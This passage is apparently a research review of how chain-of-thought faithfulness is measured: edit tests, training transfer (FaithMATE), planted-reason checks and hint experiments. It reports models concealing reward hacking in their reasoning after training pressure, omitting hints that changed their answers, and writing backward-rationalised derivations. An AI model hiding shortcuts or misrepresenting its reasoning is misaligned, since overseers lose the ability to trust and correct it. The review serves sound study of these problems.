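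Rating the strength of edits answers part of this objection. FR(0) measures how often answers change without good reason, which is the separate measure of sensitivity to wording that Herrewijnen and colleagues ask for. Subtracting FR(0) prevents a model from scoring well just because its answers change after any edit. But the subtraction also discards information, so readers need both rates. A model with flip rates of 84% and 20% gets the same 64 points as one with 64% and 0%, although the first is more responsive and more fragile.

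Harmless edits are a fair baseline for strong edits only if they are about as large. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) paraphrased patient descriptions to different degrees and asked a small Llama model whether the patient could manage at home. Paraphrases that changed 5% of the tokens flipped 6% of the answers, and those that changed 60% flipped 14%.

Le and colleagues don't match their edits for size. For question edits, embedding distance was almost unrelated to strength, so the strong edits were probably not much larger than the harmless ones. But embedding distance doesn't measure how many words changed, so matching the number of changed words would be safer.

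Comparing edits of matched size can overturn a conclusion. Yang and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers to medical questions when they swapped the patient's gender and 14.1% when they paraphrased a sentence, so the first figure is not clear evidence of bias. They also ran 24 comparisons on two Llama models, using edits that swapped or removed the patient's gender or made the writing more hesitant or more expressive. In 14 of these, the edit changed the answers more than repeated runs of the same prompt did, but only two of the 14 also showed a larger change than a paraphrase of matched size. The two tests use different statistics, so they are not strictly comparable, but ruling out random variation evidently doesn't rule out sensitivity to wording.

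Le and colleagues took the option letter with the highest probability as the model's answer, which may have inflated FR(0) for question edits. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) attribute much of the reported prompt sensitivity to scoring methods, including scoring by probability, and find modern models more robust than earlier work suggested.

Random variation is a smaller problem here, because the models always chose the most probable token. Even then, *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that outputs can differ with the type and number of graphics cards. The original answers came from Tutek and colleagues' runs, and the answers to edited questions came from new runs. Asking the unedited questions again on the new setup would show how many flips the change of setup caused, though it seems very unlikely to have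 caused 20%.

Using only one chain of thought per question is another problem. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, argue that a single chain is inadequate for causal claims about models that could have reasoned in many other ways. They rerun the model up to 100 times from a given sentence and compare the spread of outcomes. Rating the edits to one chain more carefully cannot show whether the model's other chains would have responded the same way.

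Comparing robustness and faithfulness at equal strengths of edit also doesn't show what an unchanged answer means when the model could answer correctly without the reasoning. After the strong edit made the red giant reasoning false, the model still answered, correctly, that a red giant burns at a cooler temperature. Keeping that answer lowers FR(3), so the model scores worse for not following false reasoning.

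## Training a model on one test and checking the others

If two tests measure the same property of an explanation, training a model to score higher on one should also raise its score on the other. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, by Sun, Wang and colleagues, applies this idea in a framework called FaithMATE. Yeo and colleagues had already found that a selection rule can do well on one test and badly on another, but they did not train the model that wrote the explanations. Training is a harder check because it shows what a model does to raise its score.

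### Sample, score, train, measure

FaithMATE has four steps:

1. The model writes 40 different chains of thought for each training question.
2. One test scores all 40, and the researchers keep the best and the worst.
3. They train the model on these chains in one of two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate the best chain. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), it learns to make the best chain more likely relative to the worst.
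4. The trained model writes new chains for a separate set of questions, and every test scores them.

The transfer from test *i* to test *j* is the change in the second score after training on the first:

δ(fᵢ, fⱼ) = fⱼ(c′) − fⱼ(c)

Here *c* is a chain from the original model and *c′* is one from the model trained on test *i*. If training on added mistakes raises the score for cuts from 0.10 to 0.12, the transfer is +0.02.

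Sun, Wang and colleagues used three small open models (Gemma3-4B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B), two datasets (OpenBookQA and LogiQA) and two training methods, which gives 12 runs for each test they trained on. They measured six scores. Four come from Lanham and colleagues' edits (cuts, added mistakes, filler and paraphrases), and the fifth comes from an unlearning test. The sixth, CC-SHAP, compares which parts of the question influenced the answer with which parts influenced the explanation. They used CC-SHAP only for measurement.

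For the four edits, the score is the average fall in the probability of the original answer. If a mistake in the reasoning lowers the probability of the steel spoon from 90% to 60%, that chain scores 0.30. A large fall is good for cuts, mistakes and filler, while the ideal for paraphrases is zero. Rises and falls cancel out in the average, so a model whose probabilities swung widely in both directions could still score close to zero on paraphrases.

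### Removing knowledge from the model

A model that has learned metals conduct heat can pick the spoon no matter how badly someone damages its written reasoning. Tutek and colleagues developed the unlearning test to remove that knowledge from the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training.

The researchers get the model's answer to the spoon question without any reasoning. They take one step from its chain of thought, such as "Metals are thermal conductors", and briefly train the model to make that step's content words unlikely. A second term in the training objective keeps its predictions for other reasoning steps close to the originals. They then repeat the spoon question, again without reasoning. If the answer is no longer B, the step counts as faithful. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* states that one faithful step is enough for the whole chain to count as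 faithful. The test works only on questions where the model gives the same answer with and without its chain of thought.

FaithMATE uses a graded score, the share of steps whose removal changes the answer. Before any training on the tests, the share on OpenBookQA was 14% for Qwen, 21% for Gemma and 22% for Llama.

Siegel and colleagues would call this a test of explanatory faithfulness. It can show that the answer depends on knowledge stated in the chain, but not that the written chain led to the answer, because the chain isn't in the prompt. It also doesn't detect knowledge the model used but never wrote down.

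More worryingly, the training may damage more than its target. FaithMATE cites a 2026 study by Mitsuhashi and colleagues in which unlearning irrelevant or shuffled text also changed the score substantially. Some changed answers may therefore come from general damage to the model. The problem is worse in mathematics and code, where suppressing a number or an operator in one step can disrupt unrelated problems that use the same symbol.

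The test is also slow. It takes about 20 minutes per question on a high-end graphics card, compared with 4 seconds for the test that adds a mistake and 0.05 seconds for the one that makes a cut.

### What carried over

The table gives the number of runs, out of 12, in which each score improved. The counts combine the published results for both datasets.

| Trained on | Cuts | Mistakes | Filler | Paraphrases | Unlearning |
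|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts | 12 | 8 | 10 | 7 | 10 |
| Mistakes | 8 | 9 | 9 | 4 | 9 |
| Filler | 10 | 6 | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| Paraphrases | 10 | 7 | 9 | 12 | 11 |
| Unlearning | 11 | 8 | 11 | 6 | 12 |

Most of the numbers are above six, so the tests have something in common. But a model trained on one edit improved on another in only two-thirds of cases (96 of 144), and chance alone would give about half.

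Sun, Wang and colleagues conclude that the unlearning test is the more reliable one to train on, but the difference in their counts is small. Training on it improved the other five scores in 24 of 30 cases on OpenBookQA and 23 of 25 on LogiQA, or 85% overall. Training on one of the four edits improved the unlearning score in 40 of 48 cases, or 83%.

The 85% also leaves out Llama with supervised fine-tuning on LogiQA, which is why LogiQA has 25 cases instead of 30. The researchers excluded this run because its scores on the text-based tests were exceptionally poor. They excluded it only when counting the effects of unlearning, and kept the same model and training method in the counts for the four edits. Dropping a run because it did badly makes any method look more reliable. In that run, all four edit scores fell and CC-SHAP rose by 0.0001. Including it gives 24 of 30 on LogiQA as well, or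 80% overall, slightly below the 83% for the opposite direction. It also halves the average gains on LogiQA for cuts and filler, from about 2.2 percentage points to 1.1.

Training on unlearning still has a small advantage when only the four edits are compared. It improved scores on those edits in 75% of cases (36 of 48), compared with 67% for training on a different edit. The gains were mostly in cuts and filler, and paraphrase scores improved in only half the runs.

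The researchers suggest that unlearning carries over because the chains it favours also do well on the edits. About 95% of these chains scored as faithful on the text-based tests, but this is a low bar, because a score just above zero was enough.

Most of the changes are small. On average, training on one test moved the other edit scores by between 0.4 and 1.8 percentage points of probability, depending on the test and the dataset. Counting the improvements doesn't show their size, because a gain of 0.0001 counts as much as one of 0.09.

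For two combinations of model and dataset, the researchers also estimated margins of error by resampling the test questions. In each, 43 of the 50 changes were distinguishable from zero. These margins account for chance in the choice of questions, but not for variation between training runs. The published figures also contain some inconsistencies as large as the effects. For instance, Gemma's paraphrase score on OpenBookQA was −0.0237 before DPO training on paraphrases. After training, it is −0.0132 in one table, an improvement, and −0.0431 in another, a clear decline.

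### Do sensitivity and stability pull apart?

The clearest conflict is between the mistakes and paraphrase tests. Training on added mistakes worsened the paraphrase score in 8 of the 12 runs. Sun, Wang and colleagues suggest that training for sensitivity, which the other three edits reward, could make the answer less stable, while the paraphrase test rewards stability.

That doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because training on cuts or filler should then worsen paraphrase scores too, but they improved in 7 and 8 of the 12 runs, respectively. The conflict should also appear on both datasets, but after training on mistakes, all six OpenBookQA runs got worse and only two of the six LogiQA runs did, one of them by a negligible 0.4 points.

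However, the training did not always make models more sensitive to mistakes. The mistake score fell in three of the 12 runs, and all three used supervised fine-tuning. The paraphrase score worsened in seven of the nine runs where the mistake score rose, and in one of the three where it fell. This fits the researchers' explanation better than the overall count does, though 12 runs are not many to divide this way.

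Merging models provides stronger evidence. The researchers took pairs of models trained with DPO on different edits and added together the parameter changes from training. The table shows some results for Llama-3.1-8B on OpenBookQA.

| Trained on | Cuts | Mistakes | Filler | Paraphrases (ideal is 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1208 | 0.0966 | 0.1549 | −0.0222 |
| Cuts | 0.1478 | 0.1222 | 0.1538 | −0.0043 |
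| Mistakes | 0.1186 | 0.1911 | 0.1628 | −0.0383 |
| Filler | 0.1674 | 0.1384 | 0.1786 | −0.0107 |
| Paraphrases | 0.1495 | 0.0971 | 0.1752 | −0.0122 |
| Cuts and filler, merged | 0.3764 | 0.2264 | 0.3799 | −0.0397 |
| Cuts and mistakes, merged | 0.3073 | 0.3311 | 0.3078 | −0.0248 |
| Mistakes and filler, merged | 0.2359 | 0.2495 | 0.2661 | −0.0596 |

Across the three models there were 18 merges. Compared with the untrained models, 50 of the 54 scores for cuts, mistakes and filler went up, and all 18 paraphrase scores got worse, including in the nine merges where one of the two models had trained on paraphrases. The pattern is much more regular than in the unmerged models, perhaps because the gains in sensitivity are much larger. However, all the merges were tested on OpenBookQA, where the conflict was already clearer.

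Training on cuts raised Llama's score for cuts by 0.027 and training on filler raised it by 0.047, so it is odd that merging the two models raised it by 0.256. Merging may combine different strengths, as the researchers suggest, or it may just push the parameters further in a direction the two models share. Doubling the parameter changes in a single model would help to distinguish these explanations.

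Training Llama on mistakes lowered its paraphrase scores but made its answers more sensitive to mistakes. An added mistake lowered the probability of the original answer by 19.1 points after training, up from 9.7, while the average shift after a paraphrase grew from 2.2 points to 3.8. Both figures nearly doubled, as they would if the answer simply came to depend more on the whole text, including its wording. But the difference between them, which Le and colleagues calculate for flip rates, rose from 7.4 points to 15.3, so the trained model is better at distinguishing harmful edits from harmless ones, even though it is less stable.

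### What the models learned to write

Sun, Wang and colleagues read the Qwen chains whose scores had risen most. In eight of them, only the mistake score had risen sharply. All eight had originally contained redundant elaboration, and training shortened them from an average of 899 characters to 730. This could explain both effects of training on mistakes. When a chain makes each point only once, the model has less other text to rely on if someone inserts an error into a sentence or rewords it.

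Another example shows how a score can rise without the explanation becoming more truthful. The question is how we can see that fur colour is inherited, and the answer is that kittens look like their parents. Qwen's original chain explained inheritance before going through the options. After training, the chain went through the options first, and its score for cuts rose from 0.00 to 0.96. The researchers describe the original chain as post-hoc rationalisation, but the cut removes the last third of the chain, so a model can raise its score just by putting the decisive point later.

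Another question is which brake pads would stop a car quickest. Before training, Qwen reasoned that dry pads give the most friction but chose wet ones. After training, it still chose wet pads, but explained that water "acts as a bonding agent" and increases friction. Its score for cuts rose from 0.19 to 0.92. The new reasoning agrees with the answer, which the researchers count as an improvement in consistency. But the contradiction in the original reasoning would have made a reader doubt the answer. The new reasoning supports the wrong answer with a false claim, and the score doesn't show whether that claim produced the answer.

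Training did not generally make the models less accurate. Accuracy on OpenBookQA rose in every run, by an average of 7.8 points with supervised fine-tuning and 6.3 with DPO. On LogiQA the average change was close to zero, with individual runs ranging from a loss of 4.8 points to a gain of 5.6. Weaker models often look more faithful on these tests, but a loss of accuracy can't explain why Llama became more sensitive to mistakes, because its accuracy rose by two points. Some of the accuracy gains are surprisingly large. Qwen went from 79% to 99% on OpenBookQA after DPO training on cuts, which suggests that it also learned something about the task or the expected form of answer.

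The researchers did not collect human ratings of these chains. Like Jacovi and Goldberg, they regard human judgement as a poor measure of faithfulness. But people can judge plausibility, and it would be useful to know whether training changed it. Sun's 2026 thesis, which includes the FaithMATE study, relies on the same manual reading. Training on some tests visibly improved agreement between reasoning and answer, while training on others changed the text very little. Sun concludes that plausibility and measured faithfulness need not improve together.

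Two other results support this finding. Tutek and colleagues found that the steps the unlearning test identifies as important don't match well with the ones people find plausible. In a separate study in the thesis, people compared two ways of explaining a fact-checking model's uncertainty and rated the more faithful one as less helpful.

### Rewarding or punishing what the text mentions

FaithMATE rewards a chain of thought based on how edits affect the answer. Other training methods reward or penalize what the explanation mentions, so the model can raise its score more directly by changing what it mentions.

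Cheah and colleagues limited this risk by comparing mentions of insertions with their measured effects, so neither omitting an insertion nor repeating it is always rewarded. They also found that models fine-tuned to predict which insertions would change their answers still struggled to mention those insertions in explanations. Rewarding disclosure worked, but the gains carried over much less to new kinds of influence than to new datasets. After training on random words, Llama disclosed a user's suggested answer slightly more reliably, but Qwen did not. Training on user suggestions didn't help either model disclose random words.

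A case at Google shows what can happen without such a comparison. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) about the effect of training on a model's written reasoning. Google analysed a small existing run, not part of any production model, for reward hacking, in which a model takes shortcuts to score highly in training without properly doing the task.

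During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning. But features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the model to mention hacking less, though it comes from a single pair of runs.

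As a rough calculation, suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and that this number grew by the same 26%. The shortcuts it didn't mention would have risen from 11 to 46, while those it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. On these figures, the 61% drop must partly reflect fewer or milder words about the shortcuts the model still disclosed.

If training penalizes a model for mentioning shortcuts, the model can stop taking them or stop writing about them. Not writing about them loses less reward as long as shortcuts still earn a high score on the task. At the start of this run, the model mentioned nearly nine in ten of its shortcuts, so its written reasoning was a fairly good guide to its behaviour. Training made that reasoning a less reliable guide. Judged by its reasoning alone, the model would have appeared to improve by 61%, even though it was taking more shortcuts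 than before.

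## Checking the faithfulness tests against known cases and different judges

Comparing tests with one another, as FaithMATE does, can't show whether any of them is right, because they could all share the same fault. A more direct check is to give a test two explanations of the same answer, one faithful and one not, and see which scores higher. Researchers normally can't do this because they don't know how the model reached its answer. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, avoid this problem by planting the reason themselves.

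### One answer, two possible reasons

Zaman and Srivastava edit a model's knowledge to make two versions, one in which Berlin is the capital of France and one in which London is. When asked "Is Paris the capital of France?", both versions should answer "no", but for different reasons. The explanation "No, because Berlin is the capital of France" is faithful to the first version and unfaithful to the second.

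They call their measure causal diagnosticity. It is the share of pairs that a test puts in the right order:

diagnosticity = pairs in which the faithful explanation scores higher / all pairs

A test that ordered the pairs by tossing a coin would score 0.5.

In the main experiments, the "edit" is just a new fact in the prompt, with an instruction to use it. The explanations are also synthetic, because a model's own explanation might not mention the edited fact. There are four tasks:

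- Fact-checking uses questions like the one about Paris.
- Analogy questions ask, for example, which country completes "Athens is to Greece like Paris is to". One version of the model can use capitals. In the other, Paris is no longer a capital, so only its being a city in France leads to the answer.
- Object counting asks how many items in a list are fruits. From "countertop, grape, kiwifruit" the answer is two, and it is still two if the edit makes the countertop a fruit and the grape furniture.
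- Multi-step reasoning uses 200 StrategyQA questions. In one example, more people today are related to Genghis Khan than to Julius Caesar, and the edits give Genghis Khan seven or eleven children instead of sixteen, which is still more than Caesar's three.

Six of the seven tests are familiar: inserting random words into the question, simulatability (here without the adjustment for leakage), and the four edits to a chain of thought. The seventh is CC-SHAP, which Parcalabescu and Frank developed.

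### What CC-SHAP compares

CC-SHAP uses SHAP values, which estimate how much each input token pushed the model towards a particular output. They are calculated by comparing the model's output with and without the token, in many combinations with the other tokens. CC-SHAP computes these contributions for the answer and for each token of the explanation, then combines the explanation's contributions into a single pattern. The score is high if this pattern is similar to the answer's. In the spoon question, it would be high if "steel" and "heat" contributed most to both the choice of B and the explanation.

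CC-SHAP avoids damaged or reworded text, but Parcalabescu and Frank argue that it, like other such tests, captures only self-consistency. Suppose a model picks the steel spoon because it is the only hard object on the list, then says it did so because steel conducts heat. The word "steel" would strongly influence both the answer and the explanation, so CC-SHAP could be high even though the model used the word differently in each and the explanation is false.

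### How the seven tests did

Each cell of the table gives the diagnosticity for Qwen-2.5-7B and then for Gemma-2-9B.

| Test | Fact-checking | Analogy | Object counting | Multi-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted words | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| Simulatability | 0.01 / 0.08 | 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.01 / 0.02 |
| CC-SHAP, explanation after the answer | 0.55 / 0.54 | 0.35 / 0.90 | 0.55 / 0.47 | 0.48 / 0.56 |
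| CC-SHAP, chain of thought | 0.56 / 0.60 | 0.32 / 0.94 | 0.54 / 0.51 | 0.49 / 0.54 |
| Cuts | 0.75 / 0.42 | 0.50 / 0.30 | 0.47 / 0.29 | 0.49 / 0.47 |
| Filler | 0.82 / 0.28 | 0.55 / 0.55 | 0.43 / 0.27 | 0.52 / 0.47 |
| Mistakes | 0.49 / 0.41 | 0.58 / 0.60 | 0.58 / 0.42 | 0.44 / 0.55 |
| Paraphrases | 0.56 / 0.56 | 0.56 / 0.51 | 0.61 / 0.58 | 0.51 / 0.54 |

Each test often did no better than chance, and none clearly beat chance on multi-step reasoning. With only 200 multi-step questions, random guessing could easily produce a score of 0.55.

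The scores near zero probably reflect how the formula treats ties. The first two tests can give only two or three different marks, so the faithful and unfaithful explanations will usually tie, and a tie counts as a failure. For example, an explanation written in advance is unlikely to contain a random adjective inserted into the question later, so both explanations will usually leave it out. A test that always gave ties would score 0, which is worse than tossing a coin, even though it never rated the unfaithful explanation higher.

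Ties also affect another finding. Zaman and Srivastava scored the four edits to the reasoning both by whether the answer changed and by how much its probability changed. On Qwen, scoring by probability did better in all 16 comparisons, which they present as support for continuous scores. But for added mistakes on fact-checking, the rise from 0.07 to 0.49 took the test from constant ties to roughly chance. Fourteen of the 16 continuous scores lie between 0.43 and 0.61. Only cuts and filler on fact-checking, at 0.75 and 0.82, are clearly informative.

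Even those two results depend on how the researchers edited the model. When they changed the facts in Qwen's parameters instead of the prompt, the score for filler on fact-checking fell from 0.82 to 0.46. They report correlations of 0.90 to 0.96 between the scores from the two editing methods, and conclude that the choice of method does not significantly alter the results. Those correlations are high largely because of the two tests that score near zero with both methods. Without those tests, the published scores correlate at −0.37 on fact-checking, 0.15 on object counting and 0.89 on analogies.

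The analogy results are doubtful. To check that an edit had worked, Zaman and Srivastava measured whether the faithful explanation had lower perplexity under the edited model than the unfaithful one. It nearly always did on fact-checking, but less than half the time on analogies, perhaps because the edits contradict very well-known facts. If the edits failed, the labels are wrong too. CC-SHAP's scores of 0.32 for Qwen and 0.94 for Gemma may therefore reflect the quality of the edits more than the quality of CC-SHAP.

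Gemma's score of 0.28 for filler on fact-checking is harder to dismiss, because the edits worked there. The test usually gave the wrong explanation the higher score. One possible reason is that the prompt already contains the fact about Berlin, so replacing an explanation that repeats it with dots changes little. An explanation about London conflicts with the prompt, and removing it may change the answer's probability more. This is the known problem of a model that doesn't need its reasoning, but it doesn't explain why Qwen scored so high on the same test.

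Paraphrasing was the most reliable test, although Yeo and colleagues had counted it as a measure of robustness, not faithfulness. It scored above 0.5 in all eight cells, significantly so in five, but never above 0.61. It did much better with some larger models. With a 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen, it scored 0.94 on object counting, 0.75 on fact-checking and 0.62 on multi-step reasoning, but only 0.40 on analogies.

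A test could score high in this experiment and still fail on ordinary explanations. The faithful explanation here usually agrees with a fact in the prompt and the unfaithful one contradicts it, but ordinary explanations are rarely so easy to separate.

### Shared concepts and their effect on the answer

If consistency doesn't guarantee faithfulness, it should be possible to measure the two separately and find explanations that are consistent but unfaithful. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried this inside the model with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal state into thousands of features, only a few of them active at a time. Ideally, each feature stands for one recognisable concept.

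They recorded which features were active when the model answered directly and which were active when it answered after a chain of thought. The overlap between the two sets is a kind of self-consistency. They then removed the shared features from the direct run and took the resulting drop in the answer's probability as their measure of faithfulness.

Across five models and four datasets, the overlap was fairly high, but its correlation with the causal score was negligible to weak. Examples with above-median overlap had a 54% chance of an above-median causal effect, compared with 50% for all examples. A high consistency score therefore can't replace a causal score.

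It is less clear that the causal score measures faithfulness. Removing the shared features had almost as much effect as removing the same number of the most active features, so the score may mostly reflect how far an answer depends on its strongest features. The score also doesn't account for what the chain of thought says, and some features that mattered to the answer stood for concepts that never appeared in it. The score depends on which layer of the model researchers examine, and in Llama-3.1-8B it differed by up to 0.3 between neighbouring layers.

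### Planting a hint

Researchers can also give the model a reason to choose a particular answer without editing any facts. They ask a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to that answer. If the model switches to it, the hint presumably caused the switch. They then check whether the explanation, which the model writes itself, gives the hint as a reason.

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) used this approach. One experiment reordered the options in the example questions so that the correct answer was always the same letter. The models often followed the pattern, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) reports that the explanations never mentioned the pattern. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) tested reasoning models with several kinds of hint.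 Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned using the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

*Lie to Me* extended the test to 12 open-weight models and 498 exam questions. Each hint pointed to a wrong option, and there were five kinds of written hint:

- Professor: an expert from Stanford believes this is the answer.
- Consistency: the model chose this option in an earlier conversation.
- Metadata: tags in the prompt contain an answer key with this option.
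- Grader: the automatic grading system expects this option.
- Unethical: someone obtained this answer through unauthorised access to the answer key.

A hint counted as influential if the model changed its answer to the hinted one. This happened in 10,276 cases.

Some of those changes could have happened without the hint. Angdembay and colleagues built a similar set of cases, in which a hint towards the correct option turned a wrong answer into a right one. When they asked the same questions again without the hint, the models got 59% right. They sampled answers at random, whereas the models in *Lie to Me* always chose the most probable token and were given hints towards wrong options, so the problem should be much smaller there. Still, repeating the question without the hint is an easy control, and an explanation shouldn't lose marks for leaving out a hint that had no effect.

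### Mentioning a hint and relying on it

The test also requires deciding whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, ran three automatic classifiers on the same 10,276 cases.

The first classifier searched for 38 patterns of words, such as "the professor suggested", and classified 74.4% of the chains as acknowledging the hint. The second used the same patterns, then had a panel of three language models judge the unmatched chains by majority vote, which raised the figure to 82.6%. The third used a single judge, Claude Sonnet 4, and classified 69.7% as acknowledging the hint.

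The second classifier mixes two standards. It passes any chain that matches a pattern, regardless of how the model used the hint. The panel judges only the remaining chains, and its stricter instructions require the answer to depend on the hint. Claude applied the same strict instructions to every chain.

The gap between the second classifier and Claude varies enormously with the kind of hint.

| Hint | Patterns, then panel | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gap in points |
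|---|---|---|---|
| Professor | 97.3% | 53.9% | 43.4 |
| Consistency | 68.6% | 35.5% | 33.1 |
| Metadata | 60.4% | 69.9% | −9.5 |
| Unethical | 88.4% | 79.4% | 9.0 |
| Grader | 80.6% | 77.7% | 2.9 |

For the professor hint, 883 chains passed with the second classifier and failed with Claude, while only two did the reverse. In an example Young gives of this disagreement, a model notes that the professor suggested B, then writes, "After careful analysis of the chemical properties, I also arrive at B." The chain matches a pattern because it mentions the hint, but Claude fails it because the text presents the analysis as the reason for the answer.

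Young considers both readings defensible, and the better one depends on what the reader needs. Someone monitoring a model for outside influence can learn from this chain that the prompt contained the professor's opinion, and can then investigate. But the chain misleads a reader who wants to know why the model chose B, since the model had chosen another option before it saw the hint. Claude's standard seems more appropriate for scoring explanations.

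Claude was not always the stricter judge. In an example with a metadata hint, the model wrote that "answer D appears most consistent with the expected format". Claude accepted "expected format" as a reference to the answer key, although a person who read only the reasoning would be unlikely to guess that the prompt contained one.

The choice of classifier also changes which models look best. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of 12 with the second classifier, at 98.9%, and seventh with Claude, at 68.3%. OLMo-3.1-32B rises from ninth to third. The correlation between the two rankings is 0.67, but with 12 models it could plausibly be anywhere from 0.16 to 0.90. With both classifiers, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale ranks near the top and Seed-1.6-Flash ranks last. A model's overall score also depends on which hints worked on it. The classifiers disagree most about hints that cite a professor, and these hints count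 for more in the scores of models that follow them more often.

Young's figure of 74% for the pattern matcher, one of the three headline figures, is uncertain. It matches the average of the pattern matcher's results for each model, but the results for each kind of hint average about 82%. If the higher figure is right, the panel added almost nothing to the pattern matcher's results.

This comparison has no human labels, so it can't show which classifier is most accurate. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* shows how badly a judge can do. Zaman and Srivastava had a language model decide whether chains of thought mentioned a hint, then compared its answers with their own. The answers matched 80% of the time, but only 36% of the chains the model flagged mentioned the hint, and it flagged only 31% of those that did.

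These figures are compatible if mentions are rare. Out of 100 chains, about 16 would mention the hint. The judge would find five of them, miss 11 and wrongly flag nine others. With 20 errors in 100 chains, the agreement rate would still be about 80%, even though the judge missed most of the mentions.

Results also depend on which part of the output the classifier reads. In *Lie to Me*, a keyword search found references to the hint in about 87.5% of reasoning traces but only 28.6% of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. *Lie to Me* describes this gap as suppression, but a final answer may be too short to include reasons. Either way, a user who sees only the final answer will usually not learn about the hint.

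So many choices affect the rates that they are hard to compare across studies. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 39% in the experiment by Chen and colleagues, but in Young's data it was 74.8% with Claude as the judge and 94.8% with the second classifier. Besides using different judges, Young used more explicit hints, and the model may have changed between the two studies.

### Is an omitted hint a false explanation?

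Researchers disagree about whether reasoning is unfaithful even when a hint changed the answer and every judge agrees that the reasoning doesn't mention the hint.

Barez and colleagues say a faithful explanation must identify all the causally important factors and correctly describe how they led to the answer. It needn't list every internal computation, but a hint that changes the answer is clearly an important factor, so a chain of thought that omits it fails this standard. They think a model that rarely mentions such hints shows a sign of unfaithfulness, but that frequent mentions don't show the rest of its reasoning is accurate.

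They are worried because many people rely on these texts. They had GPT-4o classify 1,000 recent papers about chains of thought. It classified 217 as papers whose method or safety case depended on treating the reasoning as an account of the model's computation. Among medical papers, 14 of 35 did so.

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava give three kinds of evidence for their view that a chain of thought that omits the hint may be incomplete rather than false.

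The first argument is that other tests give different results from the hint test. The researchers ran the filler and unlearning tests on chains that had failed the hint test. In many settings more than 20% passed the filler test, and up to 60% did among the smaller models. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the chains eligible for the unlearning test passed it. This is weak support, since one influential step is enough to pass the unlearning test, and the filler test often did no better than chance in the same researchers' earlier experiment.

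Zaman and Srivastava also sampled 128 chains of thought for each question and estimated the chance that at least one of *k* chains that gave the hinted answer would mention the hint. With the professor hint, this chance approached 90% for Gemma-3-4B at *k* = 16. With metadata hints, it barely rose for the small models as *k* increased. They argue that this pattern suggests the explanations are incomplete, not that the models are occasionally honest.

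But the chance of at least one mention rises with the number of attempts, whatever the cause. If each chain independently has a 10% chance of mentioning the hint, 16 chains give an 81% chance of at least one mention. If each has a 0.1% chance, 16 chains give less than 2%. The curves may therefore differ only because the single-chain rates differ, and a user normally sees only one chain.

The third kind of evidence separates a hint's direct effect on the answer from its indirect effect through the chain. Researchers measure the direct effect by adding the hint to the question but keeping the chain the model wrote without it. They measure the indirect effect by leaving the hint out of the question but inserting the chain the model wrote with it.

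Suppose a hint for the spoon question points to cotton candy, which starts with a probability of 5%. With the hint and the old chain, the probability rises from 5% to 20%, so the direct effect is 15 points. With the plain question and the new chain, it rises from 5% to 45%, so the indirect effect is 40 points.

With the professor hint, the indirect effect was reliably above zero for all three small models on all three datasets, even though the chains never mentioned the professor. The reasoning therefore helped determine the answer. Results for larger models were more mixed. For Qwen-3-32B with metadata hints, the indirect effect was negative, so the chains made the hinted answer less likely.

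However, an indirect effect doesn't make the reasoning true. A chain arguing that sugar conducts heat well would also raise the probability of cotton candy, and naming the answer at the end of a chain would raise it without any argument. Barez and colleagues describe a model that was given a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer is 4. The model wrote a derivation that ended in 4, with an intermediate value of 0.8, but an analysis of its internal computation showed that it had worked backwards from the hint to find a value that fitted. Those steps would mislead a reader about where the answer came from, whether or not the final number depended on them.

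Zaman and Srivastava are right that the share of chains that omit a hint is not the share that are false. The test shows only that the model left out a factor that changed its answer. For a reader who wants to know why the model gave that answer, though, that is about the worst thing to leave out. Barez and colleagues answer the objection in one sentence, saying that any notable degree of unfaithfulness is still dangerous. That is a reasonable warning about high-stakes uses, but it doesn't establish how much unfaithfulness there is.

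### Checking against human labels

Planted reasons are artificial, so labels for ordinary explanations would be useful. *FaithCoT-Bench* provides them for over 1,000 chains of thought, which four models wrote for questions about logic, mathematics, biology and common misconceptions. Two experts marked each chain as faithful or unfaithful by looking for visible problems, such as skipped steps or reasons that selectively favour one option.

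Their final agreement was high, between 0.81 and 0.97 on a scale where 0 is chance. But they had first discussed their disagreements and discarded the cases they couldn't resolve, so these scores don't measure how often two people would agree independently.

The benchmark compared 11 ways of detecting unfaithful chains, and language models that judged the text generally did best. It scored each method by F1, which combines the share of flagged chains that are really unfaithful with the share of unfaithful chains that are flagged. For Llama-3.1-8B on logic questions, the best judge scored 77.7, compared with 47.9 for the added-mistakes test and 35.4 for random guessing. This comparison favours judges, because they read the same text that the annotators searched for signs of unfaithfulness. Judges did worse on chains from the stronger models. On mathematics, the same judge scored 73.3 for Qwen2.5-7B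 and 41.6 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

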